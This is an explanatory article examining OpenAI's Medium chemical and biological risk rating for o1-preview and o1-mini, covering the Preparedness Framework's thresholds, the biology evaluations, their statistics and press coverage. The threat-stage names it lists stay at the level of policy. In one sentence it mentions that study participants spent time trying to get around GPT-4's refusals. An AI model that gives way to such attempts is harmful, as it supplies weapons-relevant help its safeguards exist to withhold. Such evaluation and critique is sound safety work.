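# OpenAI's Medium chemical and biological risk rating for o1-preview, September 2024

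## What did OpenAI rate Medium, and on what scale?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It had trained both to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1-preview as an early version of a model still in preparation, and o1-mini as a faster model that did especially well at coding.

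OpenAI released the models with a system card, a report on its safety tests. In it, OpenAI (2024) rated both models on four kinds of catastrophic risk. They got Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy, which made them Medium overall. With the CBRN rating, OpenAI claimed that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one.

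"Medium" is a defined term here, and the definition comes from a policy that OpenAI had published nine months earlier.

### The framework behind the rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, set out how the company would track and contain catastrophic risks from its models. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. The framework had four risk categories, each with its own scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI kept the categories separate because a model's abilities may not improve at the same rate in every field, and it wanted its commitments to take effect as soon as the rating in any one category rose.

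The overall rating is the highest of the four category ratings, a rule OpenAI restated in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The overall Medium for o1-preview therefore doesn't show how OpenAI rated its biological risk. The model's Medium rating for persuasion would have been enough to produce an overall Medium, as happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low for CBRN.

Each category also gets two scores. The pre-mitigation score is for a research version of the model without the safety training that goes into the product, and the post-mitigation score is for the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on both versions. It also planned to test the unprotected version in its "worst known case", using prompts tailored to the field and copies trained further for the misuse in question. OpenAI uses the pre-mitigation score to guide how tightly it secures the model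 against theft. It may release the model only if the post-mitigation score is Medium or lower.

OpenAI expected safeguards to lower the post-mitigation score. In a mock scorecard in the framework, persuasion and model autonomy both drop from Medium to Low once mitigations are in place. For o1-preview, however, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the test results, gave the models with safeguards the same levels as those without, "to err on the side of caution", as OpenAI put it. The released models consistently refused to answer some of the biological test questions, but OpenAI did not lower the rating to reflect this. The Medium for CBRN therefore describes what the underlying models can do.

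OpenAI's Preparedness team designs and runs the tests. Some serve as "indicators", evaluations whose results the team maps to possible risk levels. When a result reaches an indicator's threshold, or looks close to it, the Safety Advisory Group examines the data further before it settles on a level, so no single score raises a model's rating automatically. OpenAI's September card gives the scores for its biological tests but does not state the threshold for any of them.

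Formally, the group only advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Under the framework, the group's chair forwards each case to leadership with a draft of next steps. Leadership makes the decision, and the board of directors receives the documents and can reverse it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board. It may act without the group, which OpenAI specified has no power to "filibuster".

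The system cards are less consistent on this point. For o1-preview, OpenAI wrote that the group "classified" the models and "determines" the level. In the *GPT-4o System Card* and the *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025), the group "recommended" a classification. The difference probably reflects loose wording rather than a change of procedure, since in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) the group still makes recommendations and leadership still decides.

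OpenAI's launch announcement mentioned "board-level review processes", including review by its Safety and Security Committee. Four days after the launch, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. Everyone with a formal say in the rating either worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. The framework also provides for qualified outsiders to audit the scorecard tests, either as often as the advisory group decides or when leadership or the board asks.

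### The four levels of CBRN risk

The table gives the CBRN scale from the 2023 framework, closely paraphrased, with the reasons OpenAI offered for drawing each line where it did.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Provide information relevant to creating CBRN threats that is about as useful as existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines. | Little changes, because those resources already exist. |
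| Medium | Give "meaningfully improved assistance" that increases the ability of existing experts in advanced CBRN-related fields to create a known threat. Examples are tacit knowledge, supplier information and plans for distribution. | Users may learn critical information faster, or get more flexible explanations, than existing resources allow. Threats become more accessible, but the risk stays limited because experts already have expertise and a reputation. |
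| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat vector, OR give meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. | A weak novel threat is a leading indicator of catastrophic new ones, against which defences such as vaccines are much weaker or absent. Opening the field to people with basic training is a major increase in access and calls for "drastic action", above all in biology and chemistry, where the material requirements are less onerous. |
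| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector, OR give meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone at all to create a known threat, OR, when connected to tools and equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. | A novel agent in the most dangerous class could kill millions. Access for anyone is the maximum possible access. Automation would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale. |

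The levels in the table differ in how skilled the person is and how new the threat is. Medium covers trained experts working on threats that already exist. A model is High if it lets an expert develop a new threat, even if the model is useless to beginners, or if it lets someone with an introductory course create any CBRN threat, even a very old one.

Showing that a model helps experts is therefore not enough to rate it Medium. OpenAI must also show that experts cannot use the model to develop a novel threat, and that people with basic training cannot use it to create any threat. In its September summary, OpenAI addressed only the second requirement, about beginners. None of the six biological evaluations it listed was designed to measure help with novel threats. OpenAI added such an evaluation in December, for the full o1.

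The scale also leaves some people out. Suppose a model gave decisive help to someone with a biology degree and a year or two in a laboratory, but not to a student who had just finished an introductory course. Medium does not describe this case, because the graduate is hardly an "existing expert" in an advanced field, and High as written does not clearly describe it either. The card's term "non-experts" covers the graduate, the student and a complete outsider.

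Medium and High both depend on the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI did not quantify. For cybersecurity, by contrast, it suggested that Medium begins where a model saves operators more than half their time on key tasks. The closest it came to a measure for CBRN was a comparison in its mock scorecard, in which people do a written planning task with either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model. One set of participants would have doctorates in relevant fields and another would be undergraduates with some coursework. If the model makes no difference to their success, it is rated Low. All the percentages in the comparison are placeholders, and OpenAI labelled the whole thing illustrative. It did not say how large a difference would count as "meaningful".

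OpenAI wrote in the framework that the empirical study of catastrophic risk from such models was "nascent", and that its levels and thresholds from Medium upwards were therefore "speculative" and would change with further research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the policy in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He was very happy that it existed and said it exceeded his expectations, but he also found it very vague in several places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high. Because there was no published, measurable cutoff for Medium, OpenAI was reporting a committee's judgment when it wrote that o1-preview met the threshold.

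### OpenAI's reasons for Medium

OpenAI gave its case in three sentences at the head of the biology section, and each does a different job.

OpenAI rated the risk Medium because the tests showed that both models could help specialists with the "operational planning" needed to recreate an existing biological threat. OpenAI did not say that an expert with o1-preview would succeed where the same expert without it would fail. But the definition of Medium requires only an increase in ability, and its examples include supplier information and plans for distribution, so help with planning is enough.

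OpenAI then said that the added risk is small because such experts already know a great deal. This repeats the rationale for Medium in the 2023 framework and is not a finding about o1-preview. The framework had also cited experts' reputation, presumably because a person with a career in the field has something to lose, but the September version mentions only their expertise. It also adds a warning that the capability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". The framework had used "leading indicator" for weak novel threats, one of the triggers for High. Applying the term to Medium makes the rating a signal of what later models might do as well as an assessment of these two.

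OpenAI did not rate the models High because it judged that they do not enable non-experts to create biological threats. It wrote that doing so requires hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace".

That sentence claims that creating a biological threat requires practical laboratory skill and that the models cannot replace that skill. Even if both claims are true, they do not fully address the definition of High, which is that a model's assistance enables a person with basic training to create a threat. A model could meet that definition without replacing laboratory skill. Human supervisors do not do students' laboratory work for them, but they teach techniques that the students could not have learned from a book.

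In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy writing in a personal capacity, put the boundary between Medium and High in much the same place. He argued that a layperson would need more help than an expert, most importantly coaching and troubleshooting for hands-on work. On his reading, Medium means that a model supplies advanced knowledge, and High means that it also provides coaching in the laboratory. If he is right, tests should measure how well o1-preview coaches, which an argument about what the model cannot replace does not establish.

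### A CBRN label on a biological rating

The category is labeled CBRN on the scorecard, but the system card's section on it is titled "Biological Threat Creation", and all six evaluations listed there concern biology. The term "bioweapons" in The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, a news report that reproduced the scorecard, is therefore more accurate than "CBRN".

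OpenAI did run some chemistry tests, but by its own account they played no part in the rating. They were among the evaluations it called contextual, which it defined in an appendix as ones that "do not inform risk levels". OpenAI left the results of these evaluations out of the card. They included biology questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions; biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction; and a dataset on the structure of organic molecules.

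The card includes remarks on chemistry from outside scientists who tried the models for OpenAI. They found that o1-preview could write plausible laboratory protocols but gave very misleading safety information. It also refused requests about chemical weapons inconsistently, but they did not consider this a significant risk, because the model could not plan a synthesis. OpenAI reported these observations separately from the tests behind the scorecard. It listed no tests for radiological and nuclear threats.

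This was less than OpenAI had sketched in 2023, when its mock scorecard included chemical, nuclear and radiological specialists in the search-engine comparison. OpenAI said it focused on biological threats because they are "the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry".

That reason is hardly needed to show that the models reached Medium. The definition refers to a known CBRN threat, and a biological threat qualifies. A model that gives experts real help in biology is therefore Medium for CBRN, regardless of what it can do with chemistry or reactors.

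The claim that the models stayed below High depends much more on that reason. A result from biology extends to the other three fields only if a beginner would find those fields at least as hard, even with the model's help. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, because the materials are so hard to get. It is less plausible for chemistry, because OpenAI's own framework lists biological and chemical risks together as the ones with less onerous material requirements.

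OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. In that model's system card, OpenAI (2024) renamed the section "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation" and again rated the risk Medium. It made one change to the sentence about barriers to entry, which now named chemical and biological threat creation as the area with the lowest barriers. The new heading covered chemistry, but only one of the ten evaluations listed dealt with it expressly. This was the exercise on novel threats, for which OpenAI brought in experts in chemistry as well as biosecurity. The summary of the findings still mentioned only biological threats.

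Radiological and nuclear threats now had their own section. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that lacked safety training and rated each one on the framework's four levels. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium, after additional reviewers lowered four that were initially High. The released version of o1 refused all the prompts rated Medium or High, and OpenAI rated the model Low for radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI said it had used no classified information and that a comprehensive evaluation would require work with the US Department of Energy.

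OpenAI treated refusals differently in the December card's two ratings. In the chemical and biological section, as in September, it gave the model with safeguards the same level as the model without them. In the radiological and nuclear section, some conversations with the unprotected model had reached Medium, but OpenAI gave the Low rating to a released model that refused the relevant prompts. Comparing the Medium with the Low therefore means comparing a rating that excludes the effect of safeguards with one that appears to include it.

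OpenAI also kept using the old label, CBRN. In the same December card, it wrote that o1 was Medium for "persuasion and CBRN", the same as o1-preview and o1-mini. It also marked the chemical and biological score as unchanged from o1-preview, although o1-preview had never had a score under that name. OpenAI used CBRN again in the o3-mini card of January 2025. In April 2025 it made "Biological and Chemical" the official category and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of areas for further research that did not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on what it calls systemic risks, again puts all four fields in one category.

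It was also unclear which models the rating covered. In September OpenAI wrote that its evaluations applied to "the full family of o1 models", and Righetti noticed that the company's website attached the scorecard to "o1", although the full o1 had not yet been released. The December card resolved this, because OpenAI tested the full model separately before giving it the same levels. The 12 September rating applies to o1-preview and o1-mini, and its CBRN component is based on biology tests.

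## Was this OpenAI's first Medium rating?

It was OpenAI's first Medium rating for CBRN, but apparently not its first Medium rating of any kind. The *GPT-4o System Card*, published five weeks earlier on 8 August 2024, covered OpenAI's general-purpose model for text, images and speech. The Safety Advisory Group recommended classifying GPT-4o before mitigations as "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for everything else. That made GPT-4o Medium overall as well, so o1-preview was not the first OpenAI model with a Medium pre-mitigation rating.

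GPT-4o's Medium rating for persuasion is slightly open to dispute because it was described as "borderline". OpenAI had registered its persuasion thresholds in advance, and GPT-4o's text only just crossed the Medium threshold. Participants read political articles by the model or talked to it as a chatbot, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of the twelve comparisons. Its voice version was rated Low. These results are weak support for a Medium rating, but OpenAI's scorecard gives persuasion an unqualified "Medium".

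On 13 September, the technology site Slashdot ran *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024), an excerpt from a news report that called o1-preview's Medium rating for CBRN "the highest risk that OpenAI has ever given for its models". Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, which credited the Financial Times, and Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) repeated the claim.

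The claim holds only in the sense that OpenAI had apparently never published a rating above Medium. o1-preview's overall rating was the same as GPT-4o's, and the framework's limit on releases meant that no released model could have had a higher post-mitigation score. There were also few ratings to compare it with. A forum user whose August post was also titled *GPT-4o System Card* had complained before then that OpenAI was not publishing its scorecards, which suggests that OpenAI had been publishing them for about a month when o1-preview was rated.

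### GPT-4 in January 2024: "at most a mild uplift"

The move from Low to Medium in biology was new in September. OpenAI's published tests in that field go back to *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were at student level, with at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

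The study divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and every participant did one written task for each. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and based each on a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Its graders did not know who had used the model. They gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the tacit details) and innovation. A participant who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and asked them how hard they had found each task.

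| Measure | Experts: change with GPT-4 | Students: change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | No trend; low scores throughout | No trend; low scores throughout |
| Time taken | No evidence of time saved | No evidence of time saved |
| Self-rated difficulty (1–10) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

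None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test the more tests a study contains. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. Overall, it found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was harmless. Each arm had only about 25 people, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also counted how many participants scored at least 8 for accuracy, its chosen threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Those increases were not significant either, but the effect for experts was moderately large across the five tasks combined. OpenAI pointed out that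 standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

The study also can't show whether GPT-4 helps experts more than students, although the experts gained more. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, against about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI didn't draw strong conclusions about students in general.

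OpenAI did not give GPT-4 a Preparedness rating in the study. It wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, which one would need to know to separate a Low rating from a Medium one.

### GPT-4o in August 2024: Low

For GPT-4o, OpenAI again used the internet as a comparison and fixed the problem with refusals. It randomly assigned both experts and novices to one of three arms: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific again designed questions covering the five stages, but OpenAI published much less about the results. The *GPT-4o System Card* has a chart of pass rates, and the accompanying text gives neither the number of participants nor any test of significance.

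By approximate readings of the chart, novices passed 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet alone passed about 30–50%. If those readings are right, novices with the model did at least as well as experts without it. The forum post's writer concluded that GPT-4o "clearly boosts users" on these tasks, which OpenAI had not said in words, and was puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts.

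OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-4o Low, because it judged that the model did not advance the creation of biological threats enough to meet the Medium threshold. A model that roughly doubled novices' pass rate compared with the internet does not fit the definition of Low well. In OpenAI's defence, the definition of Medium concerns experts, and passing a written question does not show that someone could make anything. Still, GPT-4o may have been closer to Medium in August than its rating suggests, in which case the increase in risk from GPT-4o to o1-preview was smaller than the change in rating implies.

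### What changed between August and September

The models did differ. In September OpenAI wrote that training models to reason before they answer could bring substantial benefits but also greater risks from "heightened intelligence". Outside scientists found a couple of cases in which o1-preview correctly answered dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) that GPT-4o could not.

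But OpenAI changed its tests at the same time. In August, people answered the long written questions with a model's help. In September, the models answered such questions alone, and an automated grader scored them. The two sets covered the same five stages, and Gryphon Scientific helped design both, but OpenAI did not say whether the questions or the marking were the same. GPT-4o appears to have scored close to zero on the September version, although novices using it passed more than half of the August questions on some stages. A person working with a model can rephrase a question, spot an error and ask again, so the two results measure different things, and the difference between them can't be used to work out how much better o1-preview was than GPT-4o.

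The September evaluations allow a fairer comparison, because OpenAI also ran GPT-4o on five of the six new ones, all except the one in which experts tried out o1-preview. On the long written questions, o1-preview was often far ahead. But on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored 69.1% without its safeguards, and GPT-4o scored 66.7%.

In August, GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low, scored 69% on what seems to be the same multiple-choice test. That is practically identical to the published score for o1-preview, which OpenAI rated Medium. OpenAI took the most common of ten answers to each question in August and the most common of 32 in September. It may also have used a different version of GPT-4o or changed the questions. Regardless of these differences, this test can't account for the higher rating.

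Another September test raises doubts about the August rating. Biologists with doctorates compared each model's answers with human ones, which OpenAI drew at random from the three best answers that experts with internet access had given in the GPT-4o trial. They preferred GPT-4o's answer 51.5% of the time for accuracy, 61.2% for ease of understanding and 54.1% for ease of execution in a laboratory. GPT-4o, which was rated Low, was thus competitive with some of the best expert answers OpenAI had. The biologists preferred o1-preview's answers even more often. If OpenAI had run this test in August, the advisory group might have seen a case for rating GPT-4o Medium, but this is uncertain because OpenAI has published no threshold for the test.

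OpenAI also reported more in September. The August card has two paragraphs and a chart on biology, while the September card has several pages, with descriptions of each test and comments from the experts. The September card contains much more evidence of useful help, partly because OpenAI reported in more detail.

The rise from Low to Medium is therefore partly due to the model itself, because o1-preview beat GPT-4o on several tests given to both. The two system cards don't contain enough information to work out how much of the rest came from the new tests, or from the advisory group judging similar evidence differently. A new rating of GPT-4o by the group, based on the September results, would have helped, but OpenAI didn't report one.

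### No novice trial in September

The September card also contains no trial like GPT-4o's, in which people with little training answered questions with and without the model. The only people who used o1-preview to answer the biological questions were six biology experts, who had access to it for a week. OpenAI reported their opinions of the model but not their scores with and without it.

This was a retreat from principles OpenAI had set out in a January study. The first was that "fully understanding information access requires testing with human participants", because models often give better information when a person guides them. Another was to measure risk as an improvement over existing resources. OpenAI also noted in the study that trials with human participants are expensive and that each one exposes a new group of people to information about biological threats. Either drawback might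 explain why OpenAI reported no novice trial for o1-preview, but it gave no reason in the biology section of the September card.

When OpenAI concluded that o1-preview helped experts, it had published no measurement of novices using the model. This omission matters more for o1-preview than it would have for GPT-4o. A model that OpenAI considers too weak to help experts is unlikely to make a beginner dangerous, but once OpenAI had found that o1-preview did help experts, it became much more important to know how much the model helped everyone else.

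### How the press reported the rating

According to Benzinga, the Financial Times reported that the technology had "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons. In the framework, that phrase describes the model's assistance rather than the recipient's ability. OpenAI's finding was narrower, covering only help with planning, and only for existing threats. Slashdot's headline left out the experts, which made it seem that anyone with an account could pose the risk. Firstpost went furthest, claiming in a 16 September headline that o1 itself "can create bioweapons", although OpenAI had found that its models could not yet automate biological laboratory tasks.

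The Decoder was more careful, reporting the Medium ratings for both persuasion and biology and giving OpenAI's reason for treating the biological risk as limited. It also noted that earlier AI models had been as persuasive as people, and sometimes more so.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that the company was being particularly "cautious" in how it introduced o1 to the public because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to Benzinga. OpenAI would still offer the model to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and to developers who wanted to build it into their own software, Firstpost reported.

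## What evidence did OpenAI have that the models helped experts?

Three of the six biological evaluations in the September card deal with what OpenAI calls sensitive information, meaning protocols, tacit knowledge and accurate planning. In one, an automated grader marked the models' answers to long written questions. In another, biologists compared the models' answers with human experts' answers. In the third, six biologists used o1-preview themselves. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave to each result, but these three tests bear most directly on its claim that the models help experts with planning.

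### Long written questions

OpenAI wrote the questions and their marking rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, which it chose for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions cover the five stages from ideation to release. OpenAI gave them to GPT-4o and to the versions of o1-mini and o1-preview without safety training, and averaged each model's accuracy over 200 trials.

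Both o1 models did well on acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly on ideation. OpenAI published these results as a bar chart without numbers, so readers can only estimate the lead over GPT-4o by eye.

OpenAI called the improvements "significant uplifts over GPT-4o", meaning only that a newer model scored higher than an older one. In most research on this subject, "uplift" means how much a model improves what a person can do. OpenAI's chart has no score for human experts, so even a very high model score would not show that an expert could learn anything from the answers.

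The poor scores on ideation barely weaken the case for the Medium rating, because ideation presumably includes choosing what to attempt, and an expert who wants to reproduce a known threat has already chosen. The scores are still odd, because in the January trial of GPT-4, OpenAI found that very few people scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for accuracy on any task except ideation. If the September questions were similar, the o1 models were weakest at the stage where people had most often got top marks.

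A bigger problem is that o1-preview graded the answers, including its own. OpenAI checked the automated grades against one trusted biosecurity expert's judgment, and revised both the rubric and the grader based on the expert's feedback. It didn't report how often the automated grades matched the expert's.

When o1-preview grades its own answers, it may well miss errors it made in writing them. A detailed rubric reduces this risk, because the grader mostly has to check whether the answer includes certain points. But an answer can include every point and still contain a mistake that would ruin the procedure. Running 200 trials averages out random variation between attempts, but it doesn't correct errors the grader makes every time.

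### Comparisons with experts' answers

In the next test, OpenAI showed 44 biologists with doctorates a model's answer next to a human expert's answer. The biologists chose which was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which gave a procedure that would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI collected 5,575 comparisons for GPT-4o and for both o1 models with and without safety training. It published win rates only for the versions below, because the o1 models with safeguards consistently refused to answer at certain stages.

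| Model (pre-mitigation) | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |

The biologists judged o1-preview's answer more accurate than the expert's in 72.4% of pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean that they preferred the model's answers as often as the experts'.

The 72.4% win rate measures how often biologists preferred o1-preview's answer, not how many of its facts were right. A biologist could prefer its answer even if both answers were wrong. The win rate also doesn't show how much better the model's answers were. A model whose answers are slightly but reliably better can have the same win rate as one whose answers are far better on most questions and worse on the rest. OpenAI combined the results for all the stages, so the win rates don't show at which stages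 the model was strongest.

#### How precise is the 72.4%?

The 5,575 comparisons came from only 44 people, or about 127 each. OpenAI didn't say how it divided them among the five model versions. If it divided them evenly, about 1,115 involved o1-preview without safety training. Treating those as 1,115 independent verdicts, the standard error of the win rate would be

√(0.724 × 0.276 / 1,115) ≈ 0.013,

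or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 70% to 75%.

But the verdicts aren't independent. A biologist who likes long, orderly answers will tend to prefer them every time, so their twenty-fifth verdict on o1-preview adds less information than their first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of verdicts by the "design effect",

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

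where m is the number of verdicts per person and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same person. Here m is about 25. OpenAI published nothing from which to calculate ρ, but a modest value of 0.1 would make the design effect about 3.4. The 1,115 verdicts would then be worth only about 325 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 2.6 points to about 5. In the most extreme case, where each biologist always gives the same verdict, there would be just 44 independent opinions and a margin of about 13 points.

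Even with that margin, o1-preview's win rate stays above 50%, so the finding that biologists preferred its answers holds despite the small number of judges. The number of judges matters more for closer results, such as GPT-4o's 54.1% for ease of execution. That would be a real lead if the verdicts were independent, but with ρ at 0.1 it could easily be a tie.

The comparison probably had even fewer human answers than judges. OpenAI used only the three best expert answers from the GPT-4o trial, presumably the best three for each question. If that trial had one question for each of the five stages, as the January study did, the comparison included only 15 human answers. A flaw in a few of them would affect hundreds of verdicts, and adding judges would not correct for it.

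#### How good were the human answers?

Comparing the models with the three best answers rather than typical ones made the test harder, which strengthens OpenAI's case. But people may have written those answers in a hurry. In the January study, OpenAI gave participants a supervised five-hour session for all five tasks, and they spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each. OpenAI didn't report the time limit for the GPT-4o trial. If it was similar, o1-preview beat what good experts could write in half an hour, whereas someone planning a real attack could take weeks.

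It is also unclear how much expertise the questions required. According to the forum post on the *GPT-4o System Card*, novices in that trial scored about as well as experts. If the questions mostly rewarded thorough searching, beating an expert on them is less impressive than it sounds.

The written format may have favoured the models too. OpenAI pointed out in January that language models tend to write long answers full of relevant details, while people don't always write down everything they have found, even when they consider it important. For the September comparisons, it reformatted the human answers to reduce differences in style, but this couldn't restore details that the experts knew and left out.

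Judges may also mistake detail for accuracy. Outside testers told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because it gave more detailed answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could lead people to rely more on false information. Biologists with doctorates should be harder to mislead than most readers, but few know every organism and technique well enough to check a long protocol from memory.

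The results for o1-mini make this worry more serious. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o1-mini had an accuracy of 7% and GPT-4o had 38%. Yet in the biological comparisons, o1-mini had a win rate of 67.4% for accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 51.5%. SimpleQA covers facts of every kind, and o1-mini may simply be much better at laboratory methods than at general knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if the judges were rewarding answers that looked carefully reasoned.

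o1-mini also had the highest score in the table for ease of execution, at 79.6%, although the biologists found its answers no easier to understand than the experts'. A procedure can look easy to carry out because it is well designed or because it leaves out the difficult parts. The biologists judged the procedures on paper, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI repeated the comparisons in December for the full o1, this time with 46 biologists, and reported win rates of 75% for accuracy, 69% for understanding and 80% for ease of execution. This is some evidence that the September result was not due to chance. However, the human answers came from the same GPT-4o trial, so any weakness in them affects both sets of results.

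### Six biologists with o1-preview for a week

In the remaining test, unlike the other two, experts used a model. OpenAI gave six biology experts access for a week to the version of o1-preview that had no safety training. They answered the long written questions and could ask the model as many follow-up questions as they liked.

All six experts found the model significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and said it sped up their searches. Two said it was significantly helpful in providing information they would not have found online. Two found it helpful for organising results and explaining technical protocols in more everyday terms. The experts also reported that its answers were consistent with what they already knew and that it helped them adapt protocols to new conditions.

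The experts also complained that the model often invented citations and struggled with the details of extremely long protocols. Some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

This evidence is relevant because the experts were doing roughly the kind of planning that OpenAI's claim is about. But there were only six of them, and even if they were a random sample of all relevant experts, a unanimous result would be compatible with a true share as low as 54%. Two of the six learned something they would not have found online, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 78%. This result matters most for the rating, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find is close to the framework's definition of Low.

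OpenAI described the six participants only as biology experts, but the framework's definition of Medium refers to experts in advanced fields related to CBRN threats. A biologist from a distant field would have more to learn from o1-preview than a specialist who had worked with similar agents for years. If most of the six worked outside the relevant fields, their enthusiasm overstates how much the model would help the experts the definition refers to.

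People also find it hard to judge how much time a tool saves them. In January, OpenAI had timed its participants and found no evidence that GPT-4 made them faster. o1-preview is a stronger model, and the six experts may well have been right that it saved them time, but OpenAI reported no timings. Checking invented citations takes time, which an expert may not subtract when filling in a survey at the end of the week.

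In December, OpenAI reported the same two counts for the full o1. All six experts said it sped up their searches, and two of the six said it gave them information they would not have found online.

### The missing control group

In its table of evaluations, OpenAI described the test with six biologists as a comparison of how well experts perform "with model assistance vs. without". But it published only the biologists' opinions, with no scores and no control group.

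OpenAI's mock scorecard of 2023 already contained a suitable design, a set of comparisons called "GPT vs search". Graders would score participants' written instructions for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and in a separate trial participants would look for suppliers. OpenAI had not promised to run these trials, but it did run two experiments of the same general kind, the January study of GPT-4 and the *GPT-4o System Card* trial.

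The table compares that design with the three tests of o1-preview.

| Test | With the model | Without the model | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT vs search" trial, as sketched in 2023 | Expert with search engine and model | Expert with search engine | Scores for written instructions |
| Long written questions | Model alone | None | Scores from an automated grader |
| Expert comparisons | Model alone | Expert with internet | Biologists' preferences |
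| Six biologists | Expert with internet and model | None | Survey answers |

The expert comparisons come closest to showing that the models helped experts, but in them the model replaces the expert instead of helping one. This is a stricter test in one respect, because nobody could correct the model's mistakes or ask it to try again. But the comparisons report which answers were preferred, which is a poor substitute for scores. OpenAI had rubric scores for the human answers, which it used to pick the best three, and it scored the models' answers with a rubric too, but it didn't publish the two sets of scores side by side.

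If the questions were the same, OpenAI could also have marked the six biologists' written answers with its rubric and compared their scores with those of experts who had only the internet in the GPT-4o trial. The comparison would have been crude, with very few people and no random assignment, but it would have measured performance instead of opinion.

A proper trial would have been expensive. Suppose 40% of experts pass a question with the internet alone and 60% pass it with both the internet and the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would need about 95 experts in each group if each person answered one question, almost four times as many as in the January study. Asking each expert several questions would reduce the number needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers are correlated, as the judges' verdicts are.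 Recruiting and vetting almost 200 experts before every release would be a lot to ask, but OpenAI could have run a smaller trial and reported the uncertainty.

### From these results to Medium

OpenAI has to make two inferences to conclude from the test results that the models meet its definition of Medium. The first is that experts would write better plans with the models than without them. The second is that better plans would make those experts more able to create a known threat.

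The evidence for the first inference is fairly good. If o1-preview gives a better answer than the best experts could write using the internet, an expert with access to the model could copy its answer. This assumes that experts would use the model and recognise good advice from it, which isn't guaranteed. In January, OpenAI found that a small but significant fraction of the people with access to GPT-4 never used it. But the six biologists did use o1-preview, and all of them found it useful. The comparisons are evidence that the answers were good, and the survey is evidence that experts could make use of them, so it would be surprising if a randomised trial found that o1-preview gave experts no help with the written questions.

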